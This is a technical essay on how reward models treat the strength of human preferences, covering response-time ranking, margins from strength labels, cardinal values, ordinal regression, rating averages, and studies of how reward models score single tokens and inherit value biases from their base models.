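Even if response time reflects strength, a developer can't compare the times of different people directly. Suppose one annotator takes 20 seconds over one comparison and 40 over another, while a slower colleague takes 60 and 90. Going by raw times, both of the first annotator's preferences would seem stronger than both of the colleague's. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by comparing times only within a group, such as one annotator's judgments, and using only their order. It would treat the 20-second preference as stronger than the 40-second one, and the 60-second preference as stronger than the 90-second one, without assuming how much stronger.

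For each group, training works like this:

1. Sort the comparisons from the strongest signal to the weakest.
2. Add an imaginary comparison with a gap of 0 to the end of the list.
3. Adjust the reward model to make this order as probable as possible.

The probability comes from the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to rankings. The chance that a comparison comes next in the list is e^d, where d is the gap between its two scores, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all the comparisons not yet placed. Suppose the reward model gives the 20-second comparison a gap of 2 and the 40-second one a gap of 1. The probability of the right order is

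e² / (e² + e¹ + 1) × e¹ / (e¹ + 1) ≈ 0.67 × 0.73 ≈ 0.49.

If the model gave the gaps the other way round, the probability would be only about 0.22, so training would push the model to correct them. The imaginary comparison keeps the gaps above zero, so the model learns which response won. When a group contains only one comparison, the formula reduces to e^d / (e^d + 1), the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability.

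Kaufmann and colleagues, citing Suppes and Winet, note that a ranking of preference differences can in theory be enough to recover their sizes. But that result requires consistent rankings over a very rich set of options, while ResponseRank gets short, noisy rankings of whatever comparisons happened to be in the same group.

#### Measuring whether a model has learned distances

Kaufmann and colleagues also propose a score for how well a model has learned the sizes of preferences, called the Pearson distance correlation. It is the correlation, across many pairs of items, between the true and predicted gaps within each pair, ignoring their signs. A model with perfect spacing scores 1, and changing the unit or the zero of its scale doesn't affect the score. Because the score ignores signs, a model that ranked everything exactly backwards could also score 1, so they report it alongside accuracy.

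A score significantly above 0 can arise from order alone, although they say it means that a model has learned something about sizes. Suppose three responses have true values of 0, 1 and 4, and a model that knows only their order gives them 0, 1 and 2. The true gaps are 1, 3 and 4, and the predicted gaps are 1, 1 and 2. The correlation between the true and predicted gaps is 0.76, because responses that are further apart in the ranking usually differ more in value. To show that a signal has added information about sizes, a researcher has to compare the score with the one a model gets without that signal.

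Computing the score exactly also requires the true values, which nobody has for human preferences. Kaufmann and colleagues could compute it in their simulations because they chose the values themselves.

#### Results with simulated and real signals

In the simulations, the researchers generated choices and response times from the known values of artificial items. Larger gaps in value produced faster answers, and some simulated annotators were slower than others. ResponseRank needed 61–83% of the data to match a standard Bradley–Terry model, and it recovered the distances between values better. Shuffling the response times removed much of the benefit, so the gain did not come just from the training procedure. This is good evidence that the method can use response times that reflect preference strength, but the researchers had built that relationship into the data.

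They also simulated the signal in experiments on robot control and driving, using differences in the rewards that the computer environment assigned. The reward models were generally more accurate and produced better behaviour, but many of the differences were within the margin of error.

For real human judgments, they used MultiPref, a dataset in which four people compared each pair of responses and said whether their preference was slight or clear. They tried three signals and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark:

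| Signal | Result on RewardBench 2 |
| --- | --- |
| Agreement among the four annotators | 3.0 points better than Bradley–Terry |
| Stated strength, slight or clear | 0.6 points better, not statistically significant |
| Response time | poor |

Response time, the best-known indirect signal of preference strength, worked in Kaufmann and colleagues' simulations but failed on their real data. It may have failed because the annotators also had to explain and categorise their preferences, which made the times longer and less informative. A simpler task might give better results.

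Agreement did help, and the model that used it matched the final Bradley–Terry result with about 30% fewer pairs. But agreement among annotators is another form of choice rate, so it has the same problem with the typo and the dangerous medical advice. It also requires several judgments of each pair.

A model can do better on tests without having learned how strong people's preferences are. When Kaufmann and colleagues put the comparisons in a *random* order of strength, the resulting model still beat their main Bradley–Terry model on held-out pairs from MultiPref, apparently because the extra task reduced overfitting. The random order brought no such benefit on RewardBench 2, so the 3-point gain from agreement more likely comes from real information, though that information could be about how reliable each label is rather than how strong the preference is.

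### From a response to a phrase

Strength labels are likely to work less well for single phrases than for whole responses. If an editor changed only "ingested" to "take" in the leaflet, most readers who noticed would probably call the new version "slightly better", the label that people repeated less reliably after three days. The researchers in that experiment had also used a language model to select pairs with substantial differences. If nearly every change of a phrase gets the same label, the labels can't show which changes matter more.

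The editor could add finer grades, such as "very slightly better", but people would have to use them consistently. She would probably do better to collect many simple choices between two leaflets that differ only in that phrase. A strength label for two separately written responses covers all their differences at once.

Some of the words in a response may have played no part in the annotator's judgment. De Langis and colleagues found that annotators often decided before reading to the end. On average, they skipped about 22 words in the response they rejected and 16 in the one they chose. Some of the skipped words were short ones that people hardly need to look at, but skipping became more common towards the end of a response. If the clumsy sentence about ingesting a tablet comes last, an annotator may call the whole leaflet "much worse" without having read that sentence.

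## What goes wrong when ranks are used as quantities

Suppose an annotator compares two language models on three prompts and grades each win as "slightly better", "better" or "significantly better". Model A wins one prompt by "significantly better". Model B wins the other two, both by "better". The developer gives each grade a number and adds up each model's wins:

| Scores for the three grades | Model A | Model B | Winner |
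| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 2 + 2 = 4 | B |
| 1, 2, 6 | 6 | 2 + 2 = 4 | A |

Both sets of numbers keep the grades in order, so the labels are consistent with either conclusion. To choose a model, the developer has to know whether one "significantly better" is worth more than two "betters", and nobody asked the annotator that. The problem would remain even if she gave the same labels every time.

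Some results don't depend on which numbers are assigned to the ranks. If A had won two prompts by "significantly better" and B had won one by "better", A would come out ahead with any positive scores that keep the order. Before relying on a conclusion, a developer can check whether it holds when the gaps between the scores change.

### Picking a response and training a model

Whether the spacing between scores matters depends on how the developer uses them. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an early family of language models, describes two uses. In the first rounds of training, Meta's researchers sampled several responses to each prompt and trained the language model on the one with the highest score, a choice that depends only on the order of the scores. Later they added a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization, which uses the scores' numerical values.

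If β is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the original model, the best possible result of such training gives each response a probability proportional to

(original probability) × e^(reward / β).

When β is 0.5, a lead of 1 point multiplies a response's odds against a rival by e² ≈ 7.4, and a lead of 2 points multiplies them by e⁴ ≈ 55. Suppose the original model writes three responses equally often. Two sets of scores with the same order lead to quite different models:

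| Scores | Worst response | Middle response | Best response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 1, 2 | 1.6% | 11.7% | 86.7% |
| 0, 1.8, 2 | 1.1% | 39.7% | 59.2% |

The two rows are equivalent for a developer who only keeps the best response, but training on the scores produces a model that writes the middle response about 12% of the time in one case and 40% in the other. The unit of the scores doesn't matter, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, which developers tune anyway, but tuning β can't undo a change in the spacing between scores.

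### The argument that order is enough

Sun and colleagues hold that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order, but their standard for this is demanding. Under what they call order consistency, the model should rank any two responses correctly, even responses to different prompts.

They also argue that the order of responses is easier to learn than the choice probabilities in the Bradley–Terry model. Instead, they train an ordinary classifier to predict from a single response whether it won its comparison, and use the classifier's output as the reward. If annotators make more mistakes when two responses are close in quality, a model that matches nearly all of their labels will also, with high probability, match the true order.

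Sun and colleagues name two uses for which order is enough. One is optimization by sampling, such as keeping the best of several responses. The other is the contextual bandit, where a learner sees a situation, picks an action and receives a reward. Their argument works in both cases because the learner can take the best option in each situation without giving up anything elsewhere.

Ranking answers correctly can still lead to the wrong choice when the options are bundles of answers, as when a developer chooses between whole models. Suppose model X's answers to two prompts are worth 10 and 0, and model Y's are worth 5 and 4, so X is better by 10 to 9. A reward model that scores X's first answer at 8 and the other three exactly right still ranks all four answers correctly, across prompts as well as within them, but it gives Y the higher total, 9 to 8.

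Training also involves choosing between bundles, because a parameter change that improves one answer often makes another worse. The defence therefore works for a developer who filters finished responses, but not for one who trains on average reward.

### The impossibility theorem

Whitfill and Slocum need only a few steps to prove that comparisons between responses can't guarantee selecting the most preferred model:

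1. Suppose there is a method that always succeeds.
2. Give it two models that differ on two prompts. Model 1 has the better answer to the first prompt, and model 2 has the better answer to the second.
3. Imagine two developers who agree about which answer is better on each prompt. One values the two improvements at 3 and 1, so she prefers model 1. The other values them at 1 and 3, so he prefers model 2.
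4. The two developers give identical comparisons, so the method selects the same model for both.
5. That model is wrong for one of them, so the method doesn't always succeed.

Strength grades don't solve this problem. In the opening example, two developers might give the same labels but want different models, because one values the three grades at 1, 2 and 3 and the other values them at 1, 2 and 6.

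Despite the theorem, order is enough to identify the best model when one available model has the best answer to every prompt. The proof also assumes that each comparison correctly reports which response is better, so it leaves out any information that people's error rates give about how much better it is.

The title *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* also suggests more than the theorem supports. The developer in step 3 could settle the matter by saying which of the two *models* she preferred, or which of the two faults she would rather fix. Either answer would be purely ordinal. The missing information is about trade-offs between prompts, and people can supply it without naming any quantity.

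Whitfill and Slocum also proved that if a developer knows the exact willingness to pay for the difference between any two responses to any prompt, training for average reward always selects the most preferred model. The result further requires that utility is quasi-linear in money and that a model's value is a sum over prompts. A developer who could tolerate one dangerous answer but not two would violate the sum assumption, because the second dangerous answer would lower the model's value more than the first.

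### Three training experiments

Whitfill and Slocum compared direct preference optimization (DPO) with a version they call CDPO, which uses stated values. CDPO trains the model to make the gap between two responses' scores equal to the stated value.

The first experiment used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts. Labelers ranked the answers to each prompt, said how much they would pay for the better one, and then said which model they preferred overall. Each training method could only adjust the mix of the two models, and it succeeded if it gave more weight to the one the labeler preferred. CDPO succeeded in 90.27% of 401 cases and DPO in 83.29%.

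The methods disagreed in 48 cases. CDPO was right in 91.67% of them and DPO in 33.33%. These figures add up to 125%, presumably because both methods counted as right when the labeler was indifferent. If so, the labeler had a preference in 36 of the 48 cases, and CDPO matched it in 32.

This is the most direct evidence that stated values help, because the labelers themselves judged the outcome. DPO and CDPO chose the same model in 88% of cases, so spacing changed the choice in the other 12%. But the labelers stated their overall preference after naming the prices, and with only three prompts, some may have added the prices up. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several designs and expanded this one after it gave promising results, which tends to exaggerate an effect.

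The second experiment used simulated preferences. A reward model supplied the "true" value of each response, and the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on these values. CDPO used the exact difference in value between two responses, while DPO used only which was higher. CDPO improved average reward over the starting model by 50% more than DPO did. It also gained more in 2,000 training steps than DPO did in 14,000. The methods did about equally well on pairs with small differences, but CDPO did better on pairs with medium and large ones. This is good evidence that intensities would be useful if a developer had them exactly, but it doesn't test whether people can provide them.

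The third experiment repeated the training with the values that human labelers had stated in CardinalPrefs:

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Favours the better response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated value | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Favours the better response when the difference is one of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
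| Favours the better response when the difference is one of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins on Arena-Hard, a test against GPT-4 | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO got about as many pairs right as DPO, but more of the ones that people valued highly, partly by giving up accuracy on style. Whitfill and Slocum count this as a success, and for a chatbot it may be. For an editor who cares about choices like "take" or "ingested", it is a warning, because training this way will give up accuracy on wording if people place little value on it.

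The figures have no error bars, and they change greatly with β. At a β of 0.01, DPO favoured the better response 50.0% of the time and CDPO 65.0%. At 0.25, both did so only 34.0% of the time, well below the 50% expected by chance. CDPO matched or beat DPO on the three main measures at every setting, so the direction of the effect is fairly consistent. But changing β moved CDPO's accuracy by 31 points, so differences of 3 or 4 points are weak evidence. On tests of knowledge and reasoning, the two methods were within half a point of each other.

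### How strength labels became margins

Few developers ask annotators for prices. Those who use strength labels more often assign the numbers themselves. Meta's researchers had annotators grade each preference as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure", and chose a margin m for each grade. When fitting the reward model, they replaced d, the gap between the two responses' scores, with d − m in the Bradley–Terry formula.

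With no margin, a gap of 1 gives the chosen response a probability of 0.73, so training pushes only moderately for a wider gap. A margin of 3 lowers that probability to 0.12, so training pushes much harder. The gap would then have to reach 4 to bring the probability back to 0.73.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that one set of Llama 2's margins was 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the four grades. The final helpfulness model picked the response annotators preferred in 80.7% of pairs where they had graded one "significantly better", but in only 54.7% of pairs with a negligible difference. The margins improved accuracy mainly on pairs with clear differences.

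The margins also changed the spacing of the scores, which tended to split into a high group and a low group, especially with larger margins. Meta's researchers noted that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such changes and recommended more work on calibrating rewards. If a margin widens a gap from 1 to 3, then at a β of 0.5 the multiplier on the odds rises from 7.4 to about 400. A number that somebody chose for a label can therefore strongly affect what the language model writes, even if the reward model's accuracy hardly changes.

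For Llama 3, Meta's team again collected four grades but used them differently. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the team treated the top two grades as the same and discarded the rest. This sets the difference between "better" and "significantly better" to zero, which avoids inventing a size for it.

NVIDIA's researchers used the HelpSteer2 labels as weights of 1, 2 and 3, according to Afsharrad and colleagues. One "much better" pair counts as much in training as three "slightly better" pairs, but the formula doesn't require a wider gap between the two responses' scores. Another approach turns the grades into probabilities, for example 95%, 85%, 75% and 65%, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts into score gaps of 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62.

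These numbers do different jobs in training, but each scheme implies a ratio between the top grade and the next one down:

| Scheme | "Slightly better" | "Better" | Top grade | Top grade ÷ "better" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 margins | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3 merged grades | discarded | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| HelpSteer2 weights | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Probabilities, as gaps | 1.10 | 1.73 | 2.94 | 1.7 |

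If the developer in the opening example used any of these as scores, she would choose model B, because they all count the top grade as less than two "betters". That may be correct, but annotators didn't say so.

Khorasani and colleagues also use equal steps. Their method, uncertainty-normalized margin DPO (UNM-DPO), sets m(k) = k by default, so grades 1, 2 and 3 get margins in the ratio 1:2:3. In one test they multiplied every margin by 0.5, 1 or 1.5. The resulting models won 54.5%, 60.3% and 54.2% of comparisons against DPO on 224 prompts, with wide and overlapping intervals. All three settings kept the steps equal, so the test doesn't show whether another spacing would work better.

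Equal spacing can also be hard to see. Margin matching preference optimization, one of the methods tested for comparison, turns grade k into a target probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−2.2k)). The Bradley–Terry gaps for the three grades are equally spaced at 2.2, 4.4 and 6.6, but the steps appear to shrink when the grades are expressed as probabilities of about 90%, 98.8% and 99.9%.

Margins alone helped modestly in these experiments. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a reward model as judge, DPO with margins won 54.8% of comparisons against ordinary DPO on 800 prompts. SimPO, which ignores strength labels, won 58.9%. The best version of UNM-DPO won 65.3%, but it also adjusted for response length and differences between prompts. With a smaller model, DPO with margins alone won 50.6%, which is no clear improvement.

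### Giving a label a numerical definition

Liu and colleagues suggest that developers define each label for annotators instead of guessing its numerical value afterward. Their proposed guideline defines "slightly better" to mean that 75% of the population would prefer the response. The developer could then train on 0.75 directly.

This requires the labels to be right on average. If 80% of people prefer a response and annotators can only answer "better" (1), "same" (0.5) or "worse" (0), the answers must average 0.8, as they would if 60% said "better" and 40% said "same". Liu and colleagues support the assumption with a competition in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. The guesses averaged 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198.

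An ox's weight doesn't depend on the guesses, and the competitors had no reason to guess consistently too high or too low. Annotators who estimate public opinion, however, might be biased towards their own taste. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, finer-grained labels led to more accurate reward models, and including some ties also helped. But the guideline gives the label a unit by having annotators estimate how many people share a preference instead of how strong it is. An annotator who cares intensely about a difference that divides the public should answer 50%, while one comparing two texts that differ only by a trivial typo should answer close to 100%.

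### Estimating the boundaries from data

A margin also turns a label into a minimum gap between two scores. If an annotator says "slightly better" and the margin is 1, a gap of 10 satisfies the formula almost perfectly, although a gap that large should correspond to "much better". Khorasani and colleagues acknowledge that their margins don't give the probability of the label an annotator chose. A model needs boundaries between the labels to calculate that probability.

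Afsharrad and colleagues estimate such boundaries with ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. They assume that an annotator perceives the gap between two responses with some logistic noise, and that her label depends on which boundaries the noisy gap falls between. Suppose "slightly better" begins at 1, "better" at 3 and "much better" at 6. If the true gap is 4, the model predicts these labels:

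| Tie or worse | "Slightly better" | "Better" | "Much better" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 22% | 61% | 12% |

With a gap of 10, the probability of "slightly better" falls below 0.1%, so training no longer rewards a huge gap on a pair with a weak label. The developer fits the boundaries and the reward model together to maximize the probability of the observed labels. This is close to Mosier's method of successive intervals for adjectives, except that a reward model replaces the fixed position for each word.

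Their best version, which requires the boundaries to be symmetric around zero, had the highest average score in 7 of 12 comparisons with five other methods on two benchmarks. Those benchmarks test only order, because they check whether the reward model prefers the right response. Predicting the strength label on new pairs is a better test of spacing. The model chose the correct label out of seven 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. When the researchers trained a reward model with margins and fitted boundaries to its scores afterwards, the figures were 16.1% and 48.7%. The gaps produced by fixed margins evidently matched people's grades poorly.

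Afsharrad and colleagues also report that the average score gap on wrongly ranked pairs fell by 87%, from 3.83 with the ordinary Bradley–Terry model to 0.50 with theirs. Part of this drop may come from a change in the scale of the scores. If their model fits every training label, it can always improve the fit by scaling up all its scores and boundaries, so the researchers added a penalty that keeps the boundaries small, which tends to keep the scores small too. To compare the two models fairly, they could divide each model's errors by its typical gap.

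Another test shifted training labels by one level. Average accuracy on one benchmark was 0.84 with the original labels and stayed between 0.81 and 0.85 with shifted ones, even when every label was shifted. The paper's explanation is that the boundaries absorb the shift. This is an advantage if annotators are consistently too generous, but it also suggests that the benchmark is not very sensitive to strength.

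Ordinal regression estimates the spacing between ranks instead of guessing it, but the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the noise. It also uses the same boundaries for every annotator and prompt. If two groups of annotators use the labels differently, as those in HelpSteer3 seem to, the fitted boundaries will be a compromise that describes neither group. A developer could fit separate boundaries for each prompt, but Khorasani and colleagues point out that these could hide differences in scale between prompts. The fitted gaps are also in units of noise, so they have the same weakness as choice rates when used to measure importance.

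*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) takes a different approach. Its reward model gives each response a probability for every rating on a short scale, and the researchers train it to make the chosen response likely to get a higher rating than the rejected one. With three ratings, it might give these probabilities:

| | Rating 1 | Rating 2 | Rating 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
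| Chosen response | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Rejected response | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The chosen response gets the higher rating with probability

0.3 × 0.5 + 0.6 × (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.63.

This calculation uses only the order of the ratings, so the answer would be the same if the three ratings were 1, 2 and 6. The distribution can also show disagreement that a single score would hide, such as when half of readers love a response and half dislike it.

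The spacing between ratings matters again when a developer needs a single reward. Suppose one response is certain to get a 2, and another has a 60% chance of a 1 and a 40% chance of a 3. Their average ratings are 2 and 1.8, so the first gets the higher reward. If the top rating counts as 6 instead of 3, the averages are 2 and 3, and the second gets the higher reward. Training on comparisons can't determine which numbers are right. It also pushes chosen responses towards the top of the scale and rejected ones towards the bottom, so the distances between average ratings are partly a result of the training.

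The researchers add labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" to tie the ratings to quality. These labels can stop a bad response from scoring highly just because its rival was worse. But someone still has to decide which ratings count as good, and how much better a good response is than a normal one.

### Weights for minor and major errors

The same choice arises within a text whenever someone adds up its faults. Translation researchers often score a translation by subtracting a fixed number of points for each minor error and another for each major one. If a minor error loses 1 point and a major error 5, a translation with six minor errors scores worse than one with a single major error, but it scores better if a major error loses 10. In the medicine leaflet, the six minor errors might be stiff words like "ingested" and the major one a wrong dose, and few readers would agree that the stiff wording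 is worse.

The weights can also decide which translation system is better overall. Suppose two systems translate the same documents and make these errors:

| | Minor errors | Major errors | Penalty if major = 5 | Penalty if major = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System X | 240 | 20 | 340 | 440 |
| System Y | 120 | 40 | 320 | 520 |

Y is better with the first weight and X with the second. X makes 120 more minor errors and 20 fewer major ones, so the two systems tie when a major error counts as six minor ones, and X is better when it counts as more. Reporting this break-even point lets readers use their own judgment of how serious a major error is. If one system makes fewer errors of both kinds, it is better whatever the weight.

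Averaging over more documents would measure the error counts more precisely but would not justify the weight. People could help justify it by choosing between translations that differ only in their errors, such as one with six minor errors and one with a single major error. Even then, using one pair of weights would mean counting all major errors as equally bad. It would also mean assuming separability, so that the sixth stiff word in a paragraph counts as much as the first. A reader who has already noticed that the leaflet is pompous may hardly mind another "in conjunction with", or may stop reading there.

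### Averaging ratings

When researchers average ratings from 1 to 5, they also assume the steps between ratings are equal. Torrin Liddell and John Kruschke showed in 2018 that this assumption can lead researchers to find differences that don't exist, miss real ones, or get the direction of a difference wrong.

All three errors can come from the ends of the scale. Suppose people's liking for a wording follows a bell curve, and each person gives the nearest whole number from 1 to 5. Someone whose liking is 7 still has to answer 5. Wording A is one that people broadly agree on, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Wording B divides people, with a standard deviation of 2. The average rating of B depends on its average liking as follows:

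| Wording | Average liking | Average rating | What a researcher would conclude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4.5 | 4.48 | |
| B | 4.5 | 3.97 | people like A more (in fact, they like both equally) |
| B | 5.0 | 4.23 | people like A more (in fact, they like B more) |
| B | 5.6 | 4.48 | people like both equally (in fact, they like B more) |

People who love B can't rate it above the top of the scale, while its critics still have room to give low ratings. More raters would only make the researcher more confident in the wrong answer. The difference in spread is extreme in this example, but some words, such as "moist", divide people. Averages are safer when two wordings have a similar spread and few ratings fall at either end.

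Liddell and Kruschke recommend ordinal models, which estimate the boundaries between ratings and can give each item its own spread. In 2021, David Howcroft and Verena Rieser applied these models to evaluations of computer-generated text. In their simulations, ordinal models detected small differences between systems better than methods that treated ratings as evenly spaced, especially when the ratings varied a lot. Ordinal models still assume a shape for the distribution of underlying opinions, such as the bell curve in the example above.

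Researchers can also compare two wordings without assuming how far apart the ratings are, by checking what share of each wording's ratings reach each point on the scale. If one wording has the larger share at every point above the lowest, it will have the higher average no matter what numbers the ratings are given, as long as higher ratings get higher numbers. In the third row of the table, 98% of ratings for A are 4 or higher, compared with 77% for B, but only 50% for A are 5s, compared with 60% for B. A therefore has the higher average if the top rating counts as 5, but B does if it counts as 10.

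## How trained reward models score single words

A reward model can score any text, even a single word that no annotator ever compared with another. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) scored every token in the vocabularies of ten open reward models.

Christian and colleagues took nine models from the top twenty on RewardBench, a leaderboard for reward models, in January 2025, and added the highest-ranked model with 2 billion parameters. All ten were based on either Google's Gemma 2 or Meta's Llama 3 family. They gave each model the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and supplied each token in turn as the complete answer. Each Gemma-based model scored about 256,000 answers and each Llama-based model about 128,000, including word fragments, emoji and scraps of computer code. Because each token was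 a whole response, its score didn't depend on an arbitrary division of a total, unlike the token rewards in "Theory: whether a word or phrase has a value of its own".

### Reading the gaps literally

One developer trained two of the smaller models on the same preference data, but their scores for "freedom" and "love" give contradictory predictions of which word the annotators would choose. The Llama-based model scored "freedom" at 3.36 and "love" at 2.28. By the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap of 1.08 means about 75% of annotators would choose "freedom". The Gemma-based model scored "love" at 4.3 or slightly higher and "freedom" below 3.9, which means at least 60% would choose "love".

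Capital letters also changed the scores. The Llama-based model gave "LOVE" 3.25, "Love" 2.67 and "love" 2.28, so writing "love" in all capitals raised its score nearly as much as replacing it with "freedom". Capitalizing only the first letter did not always raise the score, since "Freedom" scored slightly lower than "freedom".

The ten models' average scores also varied widely, from −30.4 to 16.6. Different averages alone don't matter on an interval scale, because its zero is arbitrary. But the distributions also differed in skewness, a measure of lopsidedness that doesn't depend on the zero or the unit. Skewness ranged from 0.07, which is almost symmetrical, to 1.76, which means a long tail of high scores. Two versions of the same 27-billion-parameter model from the developer Skywork had skewness of 0.88 and 0.07. Even if those two versions had ranked every token in the same order, the relative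 sizes of the gaps between scores would have differed.

The reward models ranked the tokens differently. Christian and colleagues compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of token pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Every pair of models had a positive correlation, but some pairs agreed much more closely than others. Agreement tended to be higher between models that had similar RewardBench rankings or shared a base model, which is the language model a developer starts from. Together, these two factors accounted for 80% of the variation in agreement.

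### "Best" and "worst" are not opposites

Christian and colleagues repeated the scoring with "the best thing ever" and "the worst thing ever". The scores for "best" closely followed those for "greatest". If the scores measured how good each thing is, every word that scored higher for "best" should have scored proportionally lower for "worst".

Some words did behave this way, but many tokens scored badly on both questions. A few scored well on both, including "depends", "impossible" and "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realization that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own.

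Much of this is how a reward model should behave. A code fragment is a bad answer to either question, and "depends" is a tolerable one. The model scores each word as a reply to a question, so its score for "love" doesn't measure how much anyone likes love or the word "love".

The question also changed how far apart the scores were. Christian and colleagues used a published list that rates the sentiment of words from −5 to 5, and measured how steeply reward scores rose or fell with sentiment. When the question used "greatest", the slope was steeper among positive words than among negative ones in eight of the ten models, and when it used "best", in nine. When it used "worst", the slope was steeper among negative words on average, but in only five of the models.

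This also makes some sense, since "unpleasant" and "horrific" are about equally useless as names for the best thing ever. But it means that the gap between two words' scores depends on the question. Christian and colleagues worry that because annotators usually say which response is *better*, reward models may be less sensitive to differences among harmful responses. They did not test this by training a model on answers to "which is worse?"

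### A bonus for common words

Common words tended to score higher than rare ones. The relationship was statistically significant in all ten models for "best", eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". Positive words are also more common in English, so Christian and colleagues repeated the analysis while controlling for sentiment:

| Question | Models with a significant bonus | After controlling for sentiment |
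| --- | --- | --- |
| "best thing ever" | 10 | 2 |
| "greatest thing ever" | 8 | 5 |
| "worst thing ever" | 7 | 8 |

The paper concludes that the bonus survives the control. That is fair for "worst", but the bonus for "best" disappears in most of the models, so sentiment may explain much of the original result for "best".

Where the bonus is real, its meaning depends on its source. Christian and colleagues suspect that it comes from the base model, which learned to predict common words before any preference training. In that case, part of the gap between "take" and "ingested" would reflect how often people write each word. But the bonus may also come from annotators. *Verbalized Sampling* argues that annotators systematically favour familiar text, and that this is a main reason why trained language models give such similar answers. A bonus learned from annotators would reflect a real preference,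 and removing it would make the scores less accurate. The two explanations can't be told apart from the scores alone. A developer also couldn't correct for the bonus by subtracting a fixed amount, since it seems to vary with the question.

### Comparing the models with people

To compare the scores with human judgments, Christian and colleagues used EloEverything, a website that shows visitors two Wikipedia topics with pictures and asks which they rank higher. They collected about 1.8 million choices by 12,515 users among 7,530 items. The site had turned these choices into Elo ratings. They then had the reward models score the name of each item as an answer to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?"

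| Rankings compared | Average Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People and a reward model | 0.29 | about 65% |
| Two reward models | 0.55 | about 78% |

The ten models' correlations with people ranged from 0.22 to 0.39. All did better than chance, but even the best ordered about three in ten pairs the opposite way from the users.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from noise in the human ranking. "Evolution" appeared in 3,195 comparisons, while a few items appeared in only six. The site's users are also self-selected and may have interpreted "rank higher" differently. They ranked "Universe" first and "Gravity" seventh, which suggests they were judging importance, but "The Holocaust" last, which suggests they were judging approval. Without data on individual users, it is hard to tell how well a perfect model could have done.

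Agreement was 0.19 among the 100 items that people ranked highest and 0.08 among the 100 they ranked lowest. Both figures are below 0.29 partly because the items within each group are close together and so harder to put in order. Christian and colleagues take the difference between the groups as further evidence that the models are less sensitive at the low end. But the difference is at most suggestive, because with only 100 items one model's correlation can easily vary by 0.07 by chance, and averaging ten similar models removes only part of that variation.

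The largest individual disagreements are harder to attribute to chance. Users ranked "Human sexual activity" 45th, but its average rank across the models was 5,913th. They ranked "Black people" about 203rd, and the models' average rank was 6,591st. Christian and colleagues suspect that names for sexual topics and minority groups appear disproportionately in responses that annotators rejected as unsafe. If so, the models learned to penalise the words because of the texts they appeared in, and a low score would not measure how people feel about the word or the group.

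This comparison provides little evidence about phrasing, because the users ranked things, people and ideas. Someone who ranks "Universe" above "Sliced bread" isn't expressing a taste for the word "universe". The comparison also can't show whether the gaps between Elo ratings match the gaps between reward scores, because Christian and colleagues converted both to ranks, which discards the size of the gaps.

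### What the base model contributes

The two models that disagreed about "freedom" and "love" had the same developer and the same preference data, but different base models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether the base model was responsible by giving the same ten reward models 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst.

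This time they scored words from lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. One list covers *agency*, or individual goals ("success", "skills", "capability"), and *communion*, or relationships ("love", "friends"). On the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. On the negative questions, the pattern reversed.

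The effect sizes were moderate, between 0.40 and 0.43 standard deviations. If two bell curves are that far apart, a random value from the higher one exceeds a random value from the lower one about 61% of the time. The difference also appeared among the ten highest-scoring tokens. For Gemma-based models, an average of 5 were communion words (about relationships) and none were agency words (about individual goals). For Llama-based models, the averages were 3.67 and 2.33.

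The results were less clear for a second list, which covered moral themes. Gemma-based models ranked words about loyalty and sanctity higher than Llama-based models did, whether the question was about the best thing or the worst. This looks more like a general tendency to score those words highly than a difference in values, since a model that valued loyalty more should rank it lower as an answer to the question about the worst thing.

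#### Tracing the difference back

Christian and colleagues then looked at the language models before any reward training. They compared the probabilities that a small Gemma model and a small Llama model gave to 82 of the agency and communion nouns, and found the same split. It appeared both in the versions trained to follow instructions and in the earlier versions trained only to predict text.

They also compared the two families token by token. As in direct preference optimization, the logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities can serve as a reward, here for turning Gemma into Llama. The raw ratio is misleading for rare tokens. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a trillion and the other one in a billion, the log-ratio is 6.9, although neither model would ever write it. So they weighted the log-ratio by the token's average probability:

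score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p),

where p is the token's probability under Gemma and q its probability under Llama. The rare token's score falls to about 0.000000003. With two small models, "Freedom" had the highest score of all and "Love" the second lowest, after a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma 2 model with a Llama 3 model, at sizes from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

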